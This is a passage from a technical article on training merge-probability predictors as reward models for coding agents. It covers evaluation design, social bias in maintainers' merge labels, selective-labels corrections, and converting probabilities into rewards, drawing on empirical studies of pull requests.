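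1. Collect about 200 issues from projects that are absent from the training data. They should be newer than every training example and newer than the training cutoff of any language model inside the predictor.
2. Have the agent that is to be trained write eight patches for each issue. Give all eight the same description, so that differences in wording can't affect the scores.
3. Ask maintainers which patches they would merge, without showing them the scores.
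4. Compute the within-task AUC of the predictor, and of a baseline that ranks patches only by the number of changed lines. Choose on the training data whether the baseline should prefer short or long patches. A constant score gets 0.5.
5. Accept the predictor only if it clearly beats both. To estimate the uncertainty, repeat the calculation on random samples of whole tasks, drawn with replacement, because patches for the same task are not independent.

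The test patches must come from the agent whose patches the predictor will score, because a scorer can work for one agent and fail for another. A critic that Wang and colleagues trained only on code survival beat random choice by 7.0 percentage points when selecting among four runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did 8.1 points worse than random on runs of Claude Opus 4.5.

If half of the eight patches for each issue are acceptable, 200 issues give a margin of error of about 0.03 around an AUC of 0.5, enough to distinguish 0.55 from chance. But maintainers would have to review 1,600 patches, more than five times the number of agent patches in METR's study. With 50 issues, they would review 400 patches and the margin would be about 0.06. Hidden tests can reduce the work further by removing patches that plainly fail. Maintainers should then spend their time on issues where several patches pass, because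 the tests can't distinguish between those patches.

There is no standard passing AUC, partly because inconsistent labels limit the AUC that even a perfect judge could reach. Having a second maintainer review some of the same patches would show how often two people agree, and therefore how much the predictor could still improve.

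## Finding and removing social bias

Maintainers usually know whose patch they are reading, so a merge label reflects their response to the author as well as to the code. A predictor trained on these labels can learn to give higher scores to code that resembles the work of favoured authors, even if the developer has removed all author information from its inputs.

### How treatment of people becomes a preference about code

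Suppose a project receives 1,000 pull requests from insiders, who have write access, and 1,000 from outsiders. Maintainers merge 90% of the insiders' requests and 60% of the outsiders', whatever the description looks like. Insiders know the reviewers and write terse descriptions in 80% of their requests, while outsiders do so in only 20%. This gives the following counts:

| | Terse description | Long description |
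|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 720 of 800 merged (90%) | 180 of 200 merged (90%) |
| Outsiders | 120 of 200 merged (60%) | 480 of 800 merged (60%) |
| Everyone | 840 of 1,000 merged (84%) | 660 of 1,000 merged (66%) |

Within each group, description length makes no difference. But a model without an author column can learn only from the last row, so it scores terse requests at 0.84 and long ones at 0.66. If an agent writes two descriptions for the same code, the terse one scores 0.18 higher.

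The description works here as a proxy, a feature that predicts merges only because it indicates who the author is. In general, a model that doesn't know the author's group $a$ learns the following about a request $x$:

$$P(\text{merge} \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(\text{merge} \mid x, a)$$

In the example, the difference between the two scores is (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.18. The first factor measures how strongly the description indicates an insider, and the second measures how differently maintainers treat the two groups.

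The arithmetic is the same if insiders deserve their higher merge rate because they know the project better. An agent doesn't gain that knowledge by shortening its descriptions. Any effect of the author on merges can therefore cause problems for a reward model, even if the effect is fair.

Real proxies can also correlate with merging in the opposite direction. On Eclipse, Fan and colleagues found that changes with longer descriptions were merged more often. Hellendoorn and colleagues found that experienced contributors tend to write in the project's style, so the code itself can also be a proxy.

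### How much difference the author makes

Terrell and colleagues (2017), in *Gender differences and bias in open source*, studied about 3.1 million GitHub pull requests from 2010 to 2015. Their figures imply that maintainers merged about 86% of insiders' pull requests but only 61% of outsiders'.

Personal ties may also matter. *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) analysed 659,501 closed requests to 12,482 projects. When a request's author was a GitHub follower of the person who closed it, the odds of a merge were 2.87 times as high, with the other measured factors held constant. Including tests multiplied the odds by only 1.17. For a request with a 60% chance of being merged, the tie would raise the chance to 81%, while including tests would raise it to 64%.

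Later estimates of this effect are much smaller. *Relationship between Geographical Location and Evaluation of Developer Contributions in GitHub* (Rastogi, Nagappan and colleagues, 2018) put it at about 1.1, and *Pull Request Decisions Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) found no significant effect. One reason may be that both papers exclude requests closed by their own submitters, a step that Tsay and colleagues don't mention. Those requests would count as having no tie, because nobody can follow themselves. Some of them are patches that the submitter withdrew. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, submitters closed 44% of requests themselves, and these had a lower merge rate than requests closed by someone else.

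Rastogi and colleagues focused on where people live, using 70,740 requests from authors in 17 countries. The odds of a merge were 1.2 times as high when the author and the person deciding lived in the same country, which would turn an 80% chance into 83%. Acceptance rates were higher for same-country requests in every country except India. The odds also varied with the author's own country. Compared with authors in the United States, they were 1.46 times as high for authors in Switzerland and 0.68 times as high for those in China. Rastogi and colleagues looked for an explanation in language and geography but found no pattern.

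Nadri and colleagues fitted a regression to 1.4 million requests to study perceived race and ethnicity. The odds of a merge were 10% lower for authors perceived as Asian or Pacific Islander than for those perceived as White, and 6% lower for those perceived as Hispanic. At a base merge rate of 80%, these gaps are about two percentage points and one percentage point. Perceived race and ethnicity explained only 0.6% of the variance in outcomes.

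Terrell and colleagues identified pull request authors' genders through their Google+ profiles and found that women had a higher merge rate than men, 78.7% against 74.6%. But among outsiders, women whose GitHub profiles revealed their gender had a merge rate 12.0 percentage points lower than women with gender-neutral profiles. For men, the difference was 3.8 points.

These gaps shrank when Terrell and colleagues matched requests that were similar in other measured respects. Among outsiders with recognisable genders, men's merge rate was then 1.2 points higher than women's. Among those with neutral profiles, the rates did not differ significantly. For comparison, men's merge rate rose by 2.9 points as their experience doubled from 16 to 32 requests.

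Zhang and colleagues compared many such factors in a single regression, using 1.8 million requests. Membership of the project's core team accounted for 5.3% of the variance the model explained, and the author's gender accounted for 0.05%. When they looked only at requests decided by someone other than the author, gender accounted for 0.5%, working for the same organisation for 0.3%, and living in the same country for 0.03%.

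The size of a gap limits how much bias a proxy can pass on. If some feature of the code indicated gender as strongly as the terse description indicates insiders, a gap of 1.2 points would shift the score by 0.6 × 1.2, or about 0.7 points. The 25-point gap between insiders and outsiders would shift it by 15 points. A developer of a reward model should therefore deal with insider status first. The smaller gaps matter more if the same model also sorts a queue of human contributions, because a lower score then delays somebody's work.

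### Bias in other labels

Replacing the merge label with a more detailed one, such as pushback, doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) defines pushback as perceived unnecessary conflict with a reviewer who is blocking a change. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill and Cheng, 2022), a study by Google researchers, found that the amount of pushback varies with the code author's gender, race or ethnicity, and age. It estimates that these differences take up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours a day at Google.

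An author who faces more pushback may need more rounds of review to get the same code merged. A label such as "merged without changes" would understate the quality of that author's first version. Code survival would also fall if the author rewrote acceptable lines to satisfy a hostile reviewer.

### Separating bias from differences in the code

Most of these figures come from regressions on past requests. A regression can hold constant patch size or the presence of tests, but it can't adjust for anything the researchers didn't measure, such as whether the patch was correct. If authors from one country work on harder problems, the regression may show a lower merge rate for them even if reviewers treat everyone alike. Unmeasured differences can also hide bias. In the data of Terrell and colleagues, women's requests added a median of 29 lines, compared with 20 for men's, and were slightly less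 likely to refer to a documented issue.

The comparison between visible and hidden gender is better, because it compares women with other women. But people who choose to upload a photograph may differ from those who don't. The drop of 3.8 points for men gives a rough idea of this difference. Subtracting it from the women's drop of 12.0 leaves 8.2 points, which would measure bias if the difference in code between people who show their gender and people who hide it were the same for men and women. The much smaller gap after matching suggests that this assumption is wrong. Terrell and colleagues say that their study doesn't prove that bias among individuals causes the differences.

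Another approach is to compare how different reviewers treat the same group of authors. If developers in one country wrote worse code, their merge rate should be low with all reviewers. A higher rate only with reviewers from their own country suggests that the match between author and reviewer matters. Nadri and colleagues found a similar pattern for race and ethnicity, where merges were more likely when the author and the person deciding on the merge appeared to belong to the same group.

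However, compatriots are also more likely to be colleagues who agreed on a change in advance. Zhang et al. included both country and employer in their model. Sharing an employer had a small but significant effect, and sharing a country had none. This fits the explanation that some of the apparent preference for compatriots is a preference for colleagues, although the two studies also differ in their data and other factors.

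Only an experiment can show whether an author's name affects the decisions of a given set of reviewers. The researcher shows reviewers the same patch under different, randomly chosen names, so the code can't differ between groups. But detecting small effects requires a very large experiment. With a merge rate of about 62%, the experiment would need roughly 26,000 independent reviews under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.2 percentage points. A gap of 12 points would need about 260 per name.

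### When the author drops out

An author effect that simply adds to the score cancels out when developers compare patches for the same task. Merge probabilities aren't simple sums, but suppose the log-odds are:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{merge})}{1-P(\text{merge})} = c(\text{patch}) + a(\text{author})$$

Let patch A have a code term of 0 and patch B, by the same agent, a code term of 1:

| Author term | Probability for A | Probability for B | Difference |
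|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

B scores higher in both rows, so best-of-n selection picks it either way. But the difference in probability shrinks by more than two thirds when the author term is high. If developers train the agent on probabilities, a favoured author name will weaken the training signal. Using the log-odds as the reward avoids this, because the difference is then 1 in both rows.

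The cancellation fails if the author's identity changes how much a feature of the code counts. For example, maintainers may trust insiders to add missing tests later. A short patch without tests might then have a merge probability of 0.92 from an insider and 0.55 from an outsider, while a longer patch with tests has 0.88 and 0.70. The short patch would get the higher reward only if the developer enters the agent as an insider.

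In real merge decisions, the effect of a social factor can depend on other factors. In the model of Tsay and colleagues, the odds of a merge are 2.87 times higher if the request's author follows the person who closes it and the amount of discussion is average, but only about 1.8 times higher if the amount of discussion is two standard deviations above average. The effect of an author's employer also depends on the project. Companies generally merged their own employees' requests more often than other people's, but Zhang and colleagues found the reverse at Facebook.

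A request's author also matters when filtering training data, as in the earlier example of the 29 February fix. Suppose a developer wants to train an agent on the best human requests from the first example and keeps those that score above 0.8. A model with an author column gives every insider 0.90 and every outsider 0.60, so the filter keeps all the insiders' requests and discards all the outsiders', including 600 that maintainers merged. A model without the column keeps the 1,000 terse requests, 800 of which come from insiders. This raises the insiders' share of the training data from 50% to 80%, even though the model has no data on who wrote each request.

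Proxies are harder to deal with because they are part of the code term. The agent can choose a terse description for one patch and a long one for another, so the 0.18 doesn't cancel even when both patches have the same author.

### Deleting the author or holding the author fixed

The easiest remedy is to delete the columns about people. This stops the model from using identity directly, but it removes the bias only if the remaining inputs reveal nothing about the author. A developer can check this by training a second model to predict insider status from the same inputs. In the example, a model that guessed "insider" for every terse request and "outsider" for every long one would be right 80% of the time. If the second model does no better than chance, the inputs probably contain few proxies for insider status. If it does well, the merge predictor could be using such proxies, but the test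 doesn't show whether it is.

A less obvious remedy is to include the author during training and give every patch the same author value when scoring. With an author column, the model in the example can learn that insiders have a merge rate of 0.90 and outsiders 0.60, regardless of the description. If the developer then scores every patch as an outsider's, the terse and long versions both get 0.60.

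Choosing one author value can be awkward when the author interacts with the code, as in the example with missing tests. The developer can instead average over all author groups:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_a P(a)\,P(\text{merge} \mid x, a)$$

This formula differs from the earlier one only in replacing $P(a \mid x)$ with $P(a)$, the overall share of each group. The request no longer affects the weights, so it can't serve as a clue to its author. Both versions in the example then score 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75.

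This works only if the author and the proxy don't always go together in the training data. If every insider wrote terse descriptions and every outsider long ones, no model could separate the two effects. Even with better data, some algorithms attribute part of the author's effect to the description. Suppose half the trees in a random forest have only the author column and the other half only the description. An outsider's pull request would then score (0.60 + 0.84)/2 = 0.72 with the terse description and (0.60 + 0.66)/2 = 0.63 with the long one, so half the original gap remains. Giving every tree the author column avoids this.

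The author column also has to record insider status accurately. Terrell and colleagues found that in 5.9% of merged requests by apparent outsiders, the author had merged the request, which an outsider can't do. These people had been insiders at the time but had since changed roles, so Terrell and colleagues looked for signs of insider status in the 90 days before each request, such as closing an issue or merging another request. They also counted merging the request itself as a sign, which would leak the outcome into a merge predictor.

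Including the author as an input can weaken the reward model. Insiders may be better at something visible in the code, such as handling rare inputs, and the model can wrongly attribute the resulting merges to their status. Fixing the author value then removes some of the useful signal from the reward. A developer should compare the versions with and without the author on the within-task test, because the model that uses identity will usually have a higher overall AUC.

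### Swapping names

To test whether a model uses identity directly, a developer can change the author's name and score the same request again. The name has to change everywhere it appears, which may include the commit details, the description, and the diff itself, for instance in a copyright line. Several names from each group are better than one, since a language model may recognise a particular developer from its training data.

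For best-of-n selection, the developer should score all eight candidates for each task under every name and count how often the winner changes. This is more informative than the average change in score, because a famous name that adds 0.05 to every patch doesn't change which patch wins. For filtering, the developer should count how many patches cross the threshold when the name changes. The same procedure works for a language model that reviews code, and one variant can be a note that an AI wrote the patch.

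The model in the terse example would pass this test because it has no access to names. A developer therefore also needs to vary the suspected proxies, by rewriting a description at different lengths or renaming variables while keeping the code's behaviour the same. These variations reveal only the proxies that somebody thought to test, and they can't show by themselves whether a preference is wrong, because maintainers may have good reasons to prefer some variable names or descriptions.

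A developer can also swap names at random in the training data, which teaches the model to ignore them. But the labels stay the same, so this has much the same effect as deleting the author column, and the proxies remain.

### Comparing requests by the same author

A developer can train the model on pairs of requests by the same author, one merged and one not, instead of adjusting for the author. Training raises the score of the merged request relative to the other. Any constant advantage the author has applies to both requests, so it cancels out.

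The terse example shows the effect if we treat the insiders as a single author and the outsiders as another. The table counts the pairs in which one description is terse and the other long:

| Pairs | Terse merged, long unmerged | Long merged, terse unmerged |
|---|---|---|
| Both from insiders | 720 × 20 = 14,400 | 180 × 80 = 14,400 |
| Both from outsiders | 120 × 320 = 38,400 | 480 × 80 = 38,400 |
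| Any two requests | 840 × 340 = 285,600 | 660 × 160 = 105,600 |

When the model trains on pairs of any two requests, the preferred request has the terse description in 73% of pairs. When both requests come from the same author, this falls to exactly half, so training doesn't push the model toward either kind of description.

This method removes any constant effect of the author, including effects nobody has measured, so it needs no list of the groups that reviewers might favour. It assumes that maintainers treat the author the same way in both requests. Merge rates rise with experience, so if a pair contains an early rejection and a much later merge, the model may learn to prefer whatever habits the author picked up in between. Pairing requests made to the same project within a few months of each other reduces this problem. The two requests still usually address different tasks, and the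 model could learn that some tasks are easier to get merged. Pairs of versions of the same request, such as those in the Mathlib study, avoid this problem too.

The method also discards a lot of data, because an author with only one request, or whose requests were all merged, contributes no pairs. The programmer who fixed the 29 February crash had four of her six earlier requests merged, so she contributes 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. An author with 100 merged and 100 unmerged requests contributes 10,000, so the developer should limit how many pairs come from any one person.

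For requests written by agents, the developer should match both the agent and the person who submitted the work. Otherwise, the model could still learn which agent's style gets merged most often, or which users have good relations with the maintainers.

### Reviewing again without names

The remedies so far adjust labels from people who knew who wrote the patch. A developer can instead collect new labels from reviewers who aren't told, as METR did with its maintainers. This removes the direct effect of the author's identity, as long as the reviewers can't guess it.

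In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tested anonymous review at Google in early 2019. They gave engineers a browser extension that hid authors' names, and 300 used it for 5,217 reviews. A randomly chosen control group reviewed changes with names visible. In normal reviews, usually of code by a teammate, engineers using the extension guessed the author correctly 77% of the time, guessed wrong 2% of the time and were uncertain 21% of the time.

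The most common clues were the part of the codebase and the nature of the change, including its programming style. Other reviewers had talked to the author or found a link in the description. Some deduced who wrote the change from the review system, because if it didn't require approval from an owner of the code, the author had to be an owner. A merge predictor could use many of these clues, which is another reason to doubt that deleting names is enough.

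The results were different for "readability" reviews, in which an engineer checks that a change follows good practice for its programming language. Google assigns these reviewers at random from a large pool, so they seldom know the author. They guessed the author correctly in 5% of cases and were uncertain in 95%. A developer collecting anonymous labels should therefore recruit reviewers who don't work with the authors. Such reviewers will know less about the project, though, and may miss problems that a maintainer would see.

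Hiding names didn't seem to harm the reviews. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no significant difference in active reviewing time between the two groups, and Google was no more likely to undo changes that engineers had reviewed anonymously. But they didn't test whether bias fell, which they say would probably require a larger study.

Reviewers sometimes have a good reason to ask who wrote a change. In 47 cases, they used a button to reveal the author, sometimes to check whether that person was allowed to make the change. One author had added their own name to a file's list of owners, and the extension had hidden the name in the diff. Such requests are poor training examples for a reward model anyway, since the decision to merge them depends on the author, not the code.

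New reviews are expensive, so a developer will probably have only a few hundred. They may be more useful for checking a predictor than for training it. The developer can compare the predictor's average scores for insiders' and outsiders' patches that anonymous reviewers rated equally good. If insiders still score higher, the predictor is rewarding something about them that the reviewers didn't value.

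## Correcting for changes that were never fairly judged

Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for cases somebody chose to let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a judge has to release a defendant for anyone to learn whether the defendant would come back to court. A model trained on these outcomes may be accurate for the defendants that judges release and wrong about the rest.

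Merge records have a worse version of this problem. A pull request that a maintainer closes without reading gets the label "unmerged", the same as a patch that three people read and turned down, so the label doesn't show whether anyone judged the code.

### Where changes drop out

Some changes never enter the record because nobody submits them. The programmer who fixed the 29 February crash may have thrown away two attempts before opening her pull request, and somebody running a coding agent may throw away ten. A predictor trained on pull requests is therefore trained on few of an agent's worst patches, but it has to score them when used as a reward model.

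Maintainers also close many requests unread. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) examined 600 unmerged requests by five agents and found that 228 (38%) had no meaningful human involvement. Sometimes the agent itself closes the request. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster and found 37 requests that Devin had closed with a standard message about inactivity. No human had written anything in 26 of them.

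Two pull requests to crewAI show that a merge label can reveal little about the code. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, duplicated text in a prompt. The only response was an AI-written review posted from a maintainer's account, and Devin closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it. A training set with both requests would include the same edit as both a bad example and a good one.

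Rework during review is also a form of selection. It attaches the label to a later version of the patch, so two equally flawed first versions can get opposite labels if a reviewer has time to repair only one.

Finally, the records of some projects are no longer available. Of the 600 requests that Ehsani and colleagues sampled, 38 were no longer accessible. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the dataset behind their earlier study and could not find 45 of its 324 agent requests or 14 of its 83 human ones.

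### Small and large patches

Suppose a project receives 1,000 small patches and 1,000 large ones. Maintainers are short of time, so they review most of the small patches but few of the large ones, and they close the rest unread:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewed | 900 | 300 |
| Merged | 720 | 180 |
| Merged, as a share of all submitted | 72% | 18% |
| Merged, as a share of those reviewed | 80% | 60% |

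The raw merge rates differ by 54 percentage points, but only 20 points remain among the reviewed patches. If maintainers merge nothing unread, then for a patch with features $x$

$$P(\text{merge} \mid x) = P(\text{review} \mid x) \times P(\text{merge} \mid x, \text{review})$$

A predictor trained on all 2,000 requests learns the product. Only the second factor involves anyone's judgement of the code.

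"Unmerged" also means something different for each size. Reviewers rejected 180 of the 280 unmerged small patches (64%), but only 120 of the 820 unmerged large ones (15%). Raw merge rates can also rank the two groups in the wrong order. If maintainers had merged 90% of the large patches they reviewed, large patches would have done better in review than small ones, but their raw merge rate would still be only 27%.

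Comparing patches for the same task doesn't remove this error, because the candidates can differ in size. An agent trained on these scores would learn to prefer small changes.

### From human to agent requests

In newer data, many requests come from agents, whose merge rates vary widely. The table compares the results of Ehsani and colleagues, who studied 33,596 agent requests, with those of *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, which covers closed requests to Python projects. The raw rates for Python follow from its counts:

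| Agent | Ehsani and colleagues, raw | Python projects, raw | Python projects, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 90.7% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 37.7% | 43.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 70.3% | 59.6% |

The adjusted rates come from a mixed model, a regression that gives every repository its own baseline:

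$$\log\frac{P(\text{merge})}{1-P(\text{merge})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{agent}} + \beta_{\text{period}} + u_{\text{repository}}$$

They estimate how often each agent's requests would be merged in a repository with an average baseline. Codex's rate falls by 17 points, which suggests that many of its requests went to repositories that merge nearly everything. Claude Code moves ahead of Codex, but the difference is not statistically significant. Copilot's raw merge rate is 43% in one dataset and 70% in the other, so an agent's merge rate depends heavily on where and how people use it. Both datasets end in 2025 and may not describe current agents.

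Comparisons between agents and people also depend on the choice of repositories. Peng and colleagues compared 1,130 agent and 1,130 human pull requests meant to improve performance, drawn from the same pool of repositories and balanced by week. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' requests and 73.3% of the humans'. But the share of requests from each repository could still differ between the two groups.

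*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of code that sets up servers and networks, shows how much adjustment can change a comparison of merge rates. In the raw data, pull requests by agents that did not disclose themselves had a merge rate 8.5 percentage points above the human rate. Within the same repository, and after adjusting for size, tool and month, their rate was 4.0 points below the human rate. For disclosed agents, the gap widened from 2.6 points below the human rate to 10.4 points below.

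Even within a repository, the gap may not reflect a judgement of the code. Qi and colleagues followed 1,059 agent requests, almost all by Devin, and 953 human requests through five repositories:

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Human authors often merged their own work without approval, which Devin generally couldn't do. The merge rates were 39% for agents and 35% for humans when counting only merges by someone other than the author.

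These figures also imply that more than a third of the human merges had no approval from a second person. So changes with positive labels can be unjudged too, and a developer should consider leaving such merges out of the training data.

### Learning to recognise the workflow

Codex users typically open the pull request from their own account and can merge it themselves, often after checking the code. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts and must wait for a person to merge them. A predictor can improve its accuracy by detecting which of these workflows produced a patch.

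Description length is one clue to which agent wrote a request, since Codex writes much shorter descriptions than Copilot. In Qi and colleagues' data, the median description was 97 words for merged requests and 271 for rejected ones, but the difference was not significant when the requests of Codex, Copilot and Devin were each analyzed separately. Codex and Devin also usually state in a note that they generated the request, while Copilot almost never does.

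The maintainers' habits matter even more. In repositories where they had previously merged at most 40% of agents' requests, they merged 33% of the performance fixes, compared with 84% in repositories where they had merged over 90%. Qi and colleagues conclude that anyone using merges to measure quality needs to compare requests within the same repository.

The code still helps predict which fixes were merged in that comparison. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference held within each of the three largest agents and within repositories. Qi and colleagues also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same repository and agent, and it picked the merged fix in 33. That number is probably somewhat too high, because the code may have been improved during review and some of the pull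 requests may have been in the model's training data. The result is still a good reason to train on such pairs, though maintainers may have skipped the larger patch in some of them.

### Corrections that use recorded features

To correct for skipped patches, a developer first needs to know which pull requests got a real review, and comments are an unreliable sign of that. In crewAI, 220 of 283 agent pull requests had an AI-written review posted from the maintainer's account, and 162 of those had no other comment from anyone but the author. Maintainers may also read a patch and close it without commenting, so dropping every pull request without a visible review removes some real rejections.

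If the developer can identify the reviewed requests, one option is to train only on those and weight each one by the inverse of its probability of review:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{P(\text{review} \mid x)}$$

A second classifier can use the recorded features to estimate each patch's probability of being reviewed. In the example, a reviewed small patch gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and a reviewed large one gets 1/0.3, or 3.33. The 300 reviewed large patches then represent all 1,000, and the weighted merge rates are 80% and 60%.

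Dropping the unread patches without weighting would give the same two rates, but three quarters of the remaining examples would be small patches. This can distort test results, as well as a simple model that has to trade accuracy on one kind of patch against accuracy on another. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be biased if only selected patients get the reference test that settles the diagnosis. A predictor's AUC on reviewed requests can be biased in the same way, and the developer can use the same weights to correct it.

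Weighting depends on two assumptions. Among patches with the same recorded features, the decision to review must be unrelated to whether the patch is acceptable. Every kind of patch must also have some chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable with selective labels. If a project closes every bot's request unread, it has no reviewed bot requests to weight. If it reviews one in a hundred, each reviewed request counts as 100, and one odd decision can change the result.

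De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the human decision as the true label wherever people almost always refuse, assuming that such consistency reflects expertise. That may be reasonable for trained experts, but if maintainers never open bots' pull requests because of their workload, the method would treat those refusals as judgements of the code.

Another option is to treat closed requests as unlabelled instead of bad. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, developed this approach for a database of proteins, where a missing protein may belong there but not have been added yet. Let $y=1$ mean that a patch is acceptable and $s=1$ that it was merged. If every acceptable patch has the same chance $c$ of being merged, and no unacceptable patch is ever merged, then

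$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x)}{c}$$

Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so this version can't improve best-of-n selection. Its assumption also fails in the example. If the unread patches are as good as the reviewed ones of the same size, 1,400 patches are acceptable and 900 of them were merged, so $c$ is 0.64. Dividing 0.72 by 0.64 gives small patches a probability of 1.12, which is impossible.

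Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe a more general version in which the chance depends on the features, $e(x) = P(s=1 \mid y=1, x)$. Here it is 0.9 for small patches and 0.3 for large ones, and dividing by it gives 80% and 60% again. With $e(x)$ in place of $c$, a formula by Elkan and Noto gives the share of unmerged patches that are acceptable:

$$P(y=1 \mid x, s=0) = \frac{1-e(x)}{e(x)} \times \frac{P(s=1 \mid x)}{1-P(s=1 \mid x)}$$

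This comes to 0.29 for small patches and 0.51 for large ones. The developer enters each unmerged large patch in the training data twice, as a good example with weight 0.51 and as a bad one with weight 0.49. If the developer can tell from the record which patches maintainers reviewed and rejected, those should stay bad examples, and only the unread ones should be treated as unlabelled.

$e(x)$ is hard to estimate from merge records alone. If large patches have a low merge rate, the records don't show whether this is because few people read them or because the patches are worse. The method also assumes that every merged patch is acceptable, which isn't always true. When Qi and colleagues ran 30 merged performance fixes, nine produced no significant improvement or made the software slower.

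A developer also should not assume that most unlabelled patches are good. Qi and colleagues separately tested 23 rejected fixes that came with a report of a measured improvement, and could reproduce it in only six.

### When reviewers choose by something unrecorded

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 large patches, having agreed on 300 of them with a maintainer in a chat channel. Maintainers review only those 300 and merge 60% of them. They would have merged 20% of the other 700, so the true acceptance rate for large patches is (180 + 140)/1,000, or 32%. No column in the data separates the 300 from the 700, so weighting by the probability of review still gives 60%, as does the positive-unlabelled method, and more data of the same kind would not help.

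Without assumptions about the unread patches, the developer can only calculate a range for the share that are acceptable. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes this approach for cases where decision-makers have information that isn't in the data. In the example, between 72% and 82% of small patches are acceptable, and between 18% and 88% of large ones. The share for small patches could be as much as 64 points higher or 16 points lower than for large ones, so the developer can't tell from the record which kind is better.

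Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, offers a correction that allows for unrecorded reasons by modelling the selection step. Applied to merges, it assumes that maintainers review a patch when $z'\gamma + u > 0$, where $z$ contains recorded facts and $u$ stands for everything else, such as the chat. The average outcome among reviewed patches is then

$$E[y \mid x, \text{review}] = x'\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(z'\gamma), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

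where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The term $\lambda$ is the average of $u$ among the reviewed patches. It is 0.20 for small patches, since most of them get a review anyway, and 1.16 for large ones, which needed a strong unrecorded advantage. The factor $\rho\sigma$ measures how closely that advantage is tied to the outcome. The developer estimates the probability of review, computes $\lambda$ for each reviewed patch, and adds it to the regression for the outcome. If $\rho\sigma$ were 0.1, the corrected rates would be 78% for small patches and 48% for large ones.

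In practice, the developer needs a variable that affects whether a patch gets reviewed but not whether it is acceptable. With size as the only feature, $\lambda$ has one value for small patches and another for large ones, so the regression can't separate its effect from that of size. The number of other requests that arrived the same day might work, unless busy maintainers also review less carefully. The formula also assumes normally distributed errors and was designed for ordinary regression, not for a neural network that reads code. It is therefore more useful for checking how much of a feature's effect comes from selection than for training the reward model.

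Differences between maintainers can also help, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses them to evaluate predictions when decision-makers act on unrecorded facts. Suppose one maintainer reviews 90% of the large patches she receives and merges half of those. Then between 45% and 55% of her large patches are acceptable by her standards, whatever her reasons for skipping the rest. This range is far narrower than 18% to 88%, so her requests make a better test set than the whole project's. The result applies to other maintainers' requests only if she receives a similar mix of patches, ideally by random assignment, and judges them similarly.

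### Sending a random sample to reviewers

The most reliable correction is for the developer to collect some of the missing judgements by asking maintainers to review a random sample of the unread pull requests. Because the sample is random, the selection can't depend on a chat or anything else missing from the data.

Suppose reviewers read 100 of the 700 unread large patches and would merge 20 of them. The acceptance rate for the unread group is then about 20%, with a margin of error of 8 points. For all large patches it is 18% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%, with a margin of about 5 points. The 100 reviews narrow the range of possible rates from 70 points to about 10. The developer can also sample more heavily from the kinds of patches that maintainers skip most often. The inverse-probability weights then don't have to be estimated, because the developer chose the sampling probabilities.

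Reviewers should see the version the author first submitted, without the author's name or the outcome. METR's experiment with previously merged patches suggests that they may be stricter than the maintainers who made the original decisions. Having them review some merged patches as well is a way to check this. If they accept 68% of the merged patches, as METR's maintainers did, a 20% acceptance rate for the unread patches corresponds to about 29% (20/68) on METR's adjusted scale.

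A sample of closed requests can't include patches that nobody submitted. The developer of a reward model can fill this gap by running the agent and sending reviewers a random selection of everything it writes, including attempts that a user would normally throw away.

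## Turning merge probability into a reward, and what trials have found

A developer with a tested predictor still has to decide how to turn its output into a reward. For best-of-n selection, any conversion that keeps the order of the scores will pick the same patch. In reinforcement learning, the conversion matters because it sets the gaps between rewards, which determine how strongly each patch changes the agent.

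### Probability or log-odds

The simplest reward is the merge probability $p$ itself. The main alternative is the log-odds,

$$r = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which a neural network usually computes anyway, one step before the probability. The two scales value the same improvement differently:

| Change in merge probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
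| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.990 to 0.999 | 0.009 | 2.31 |

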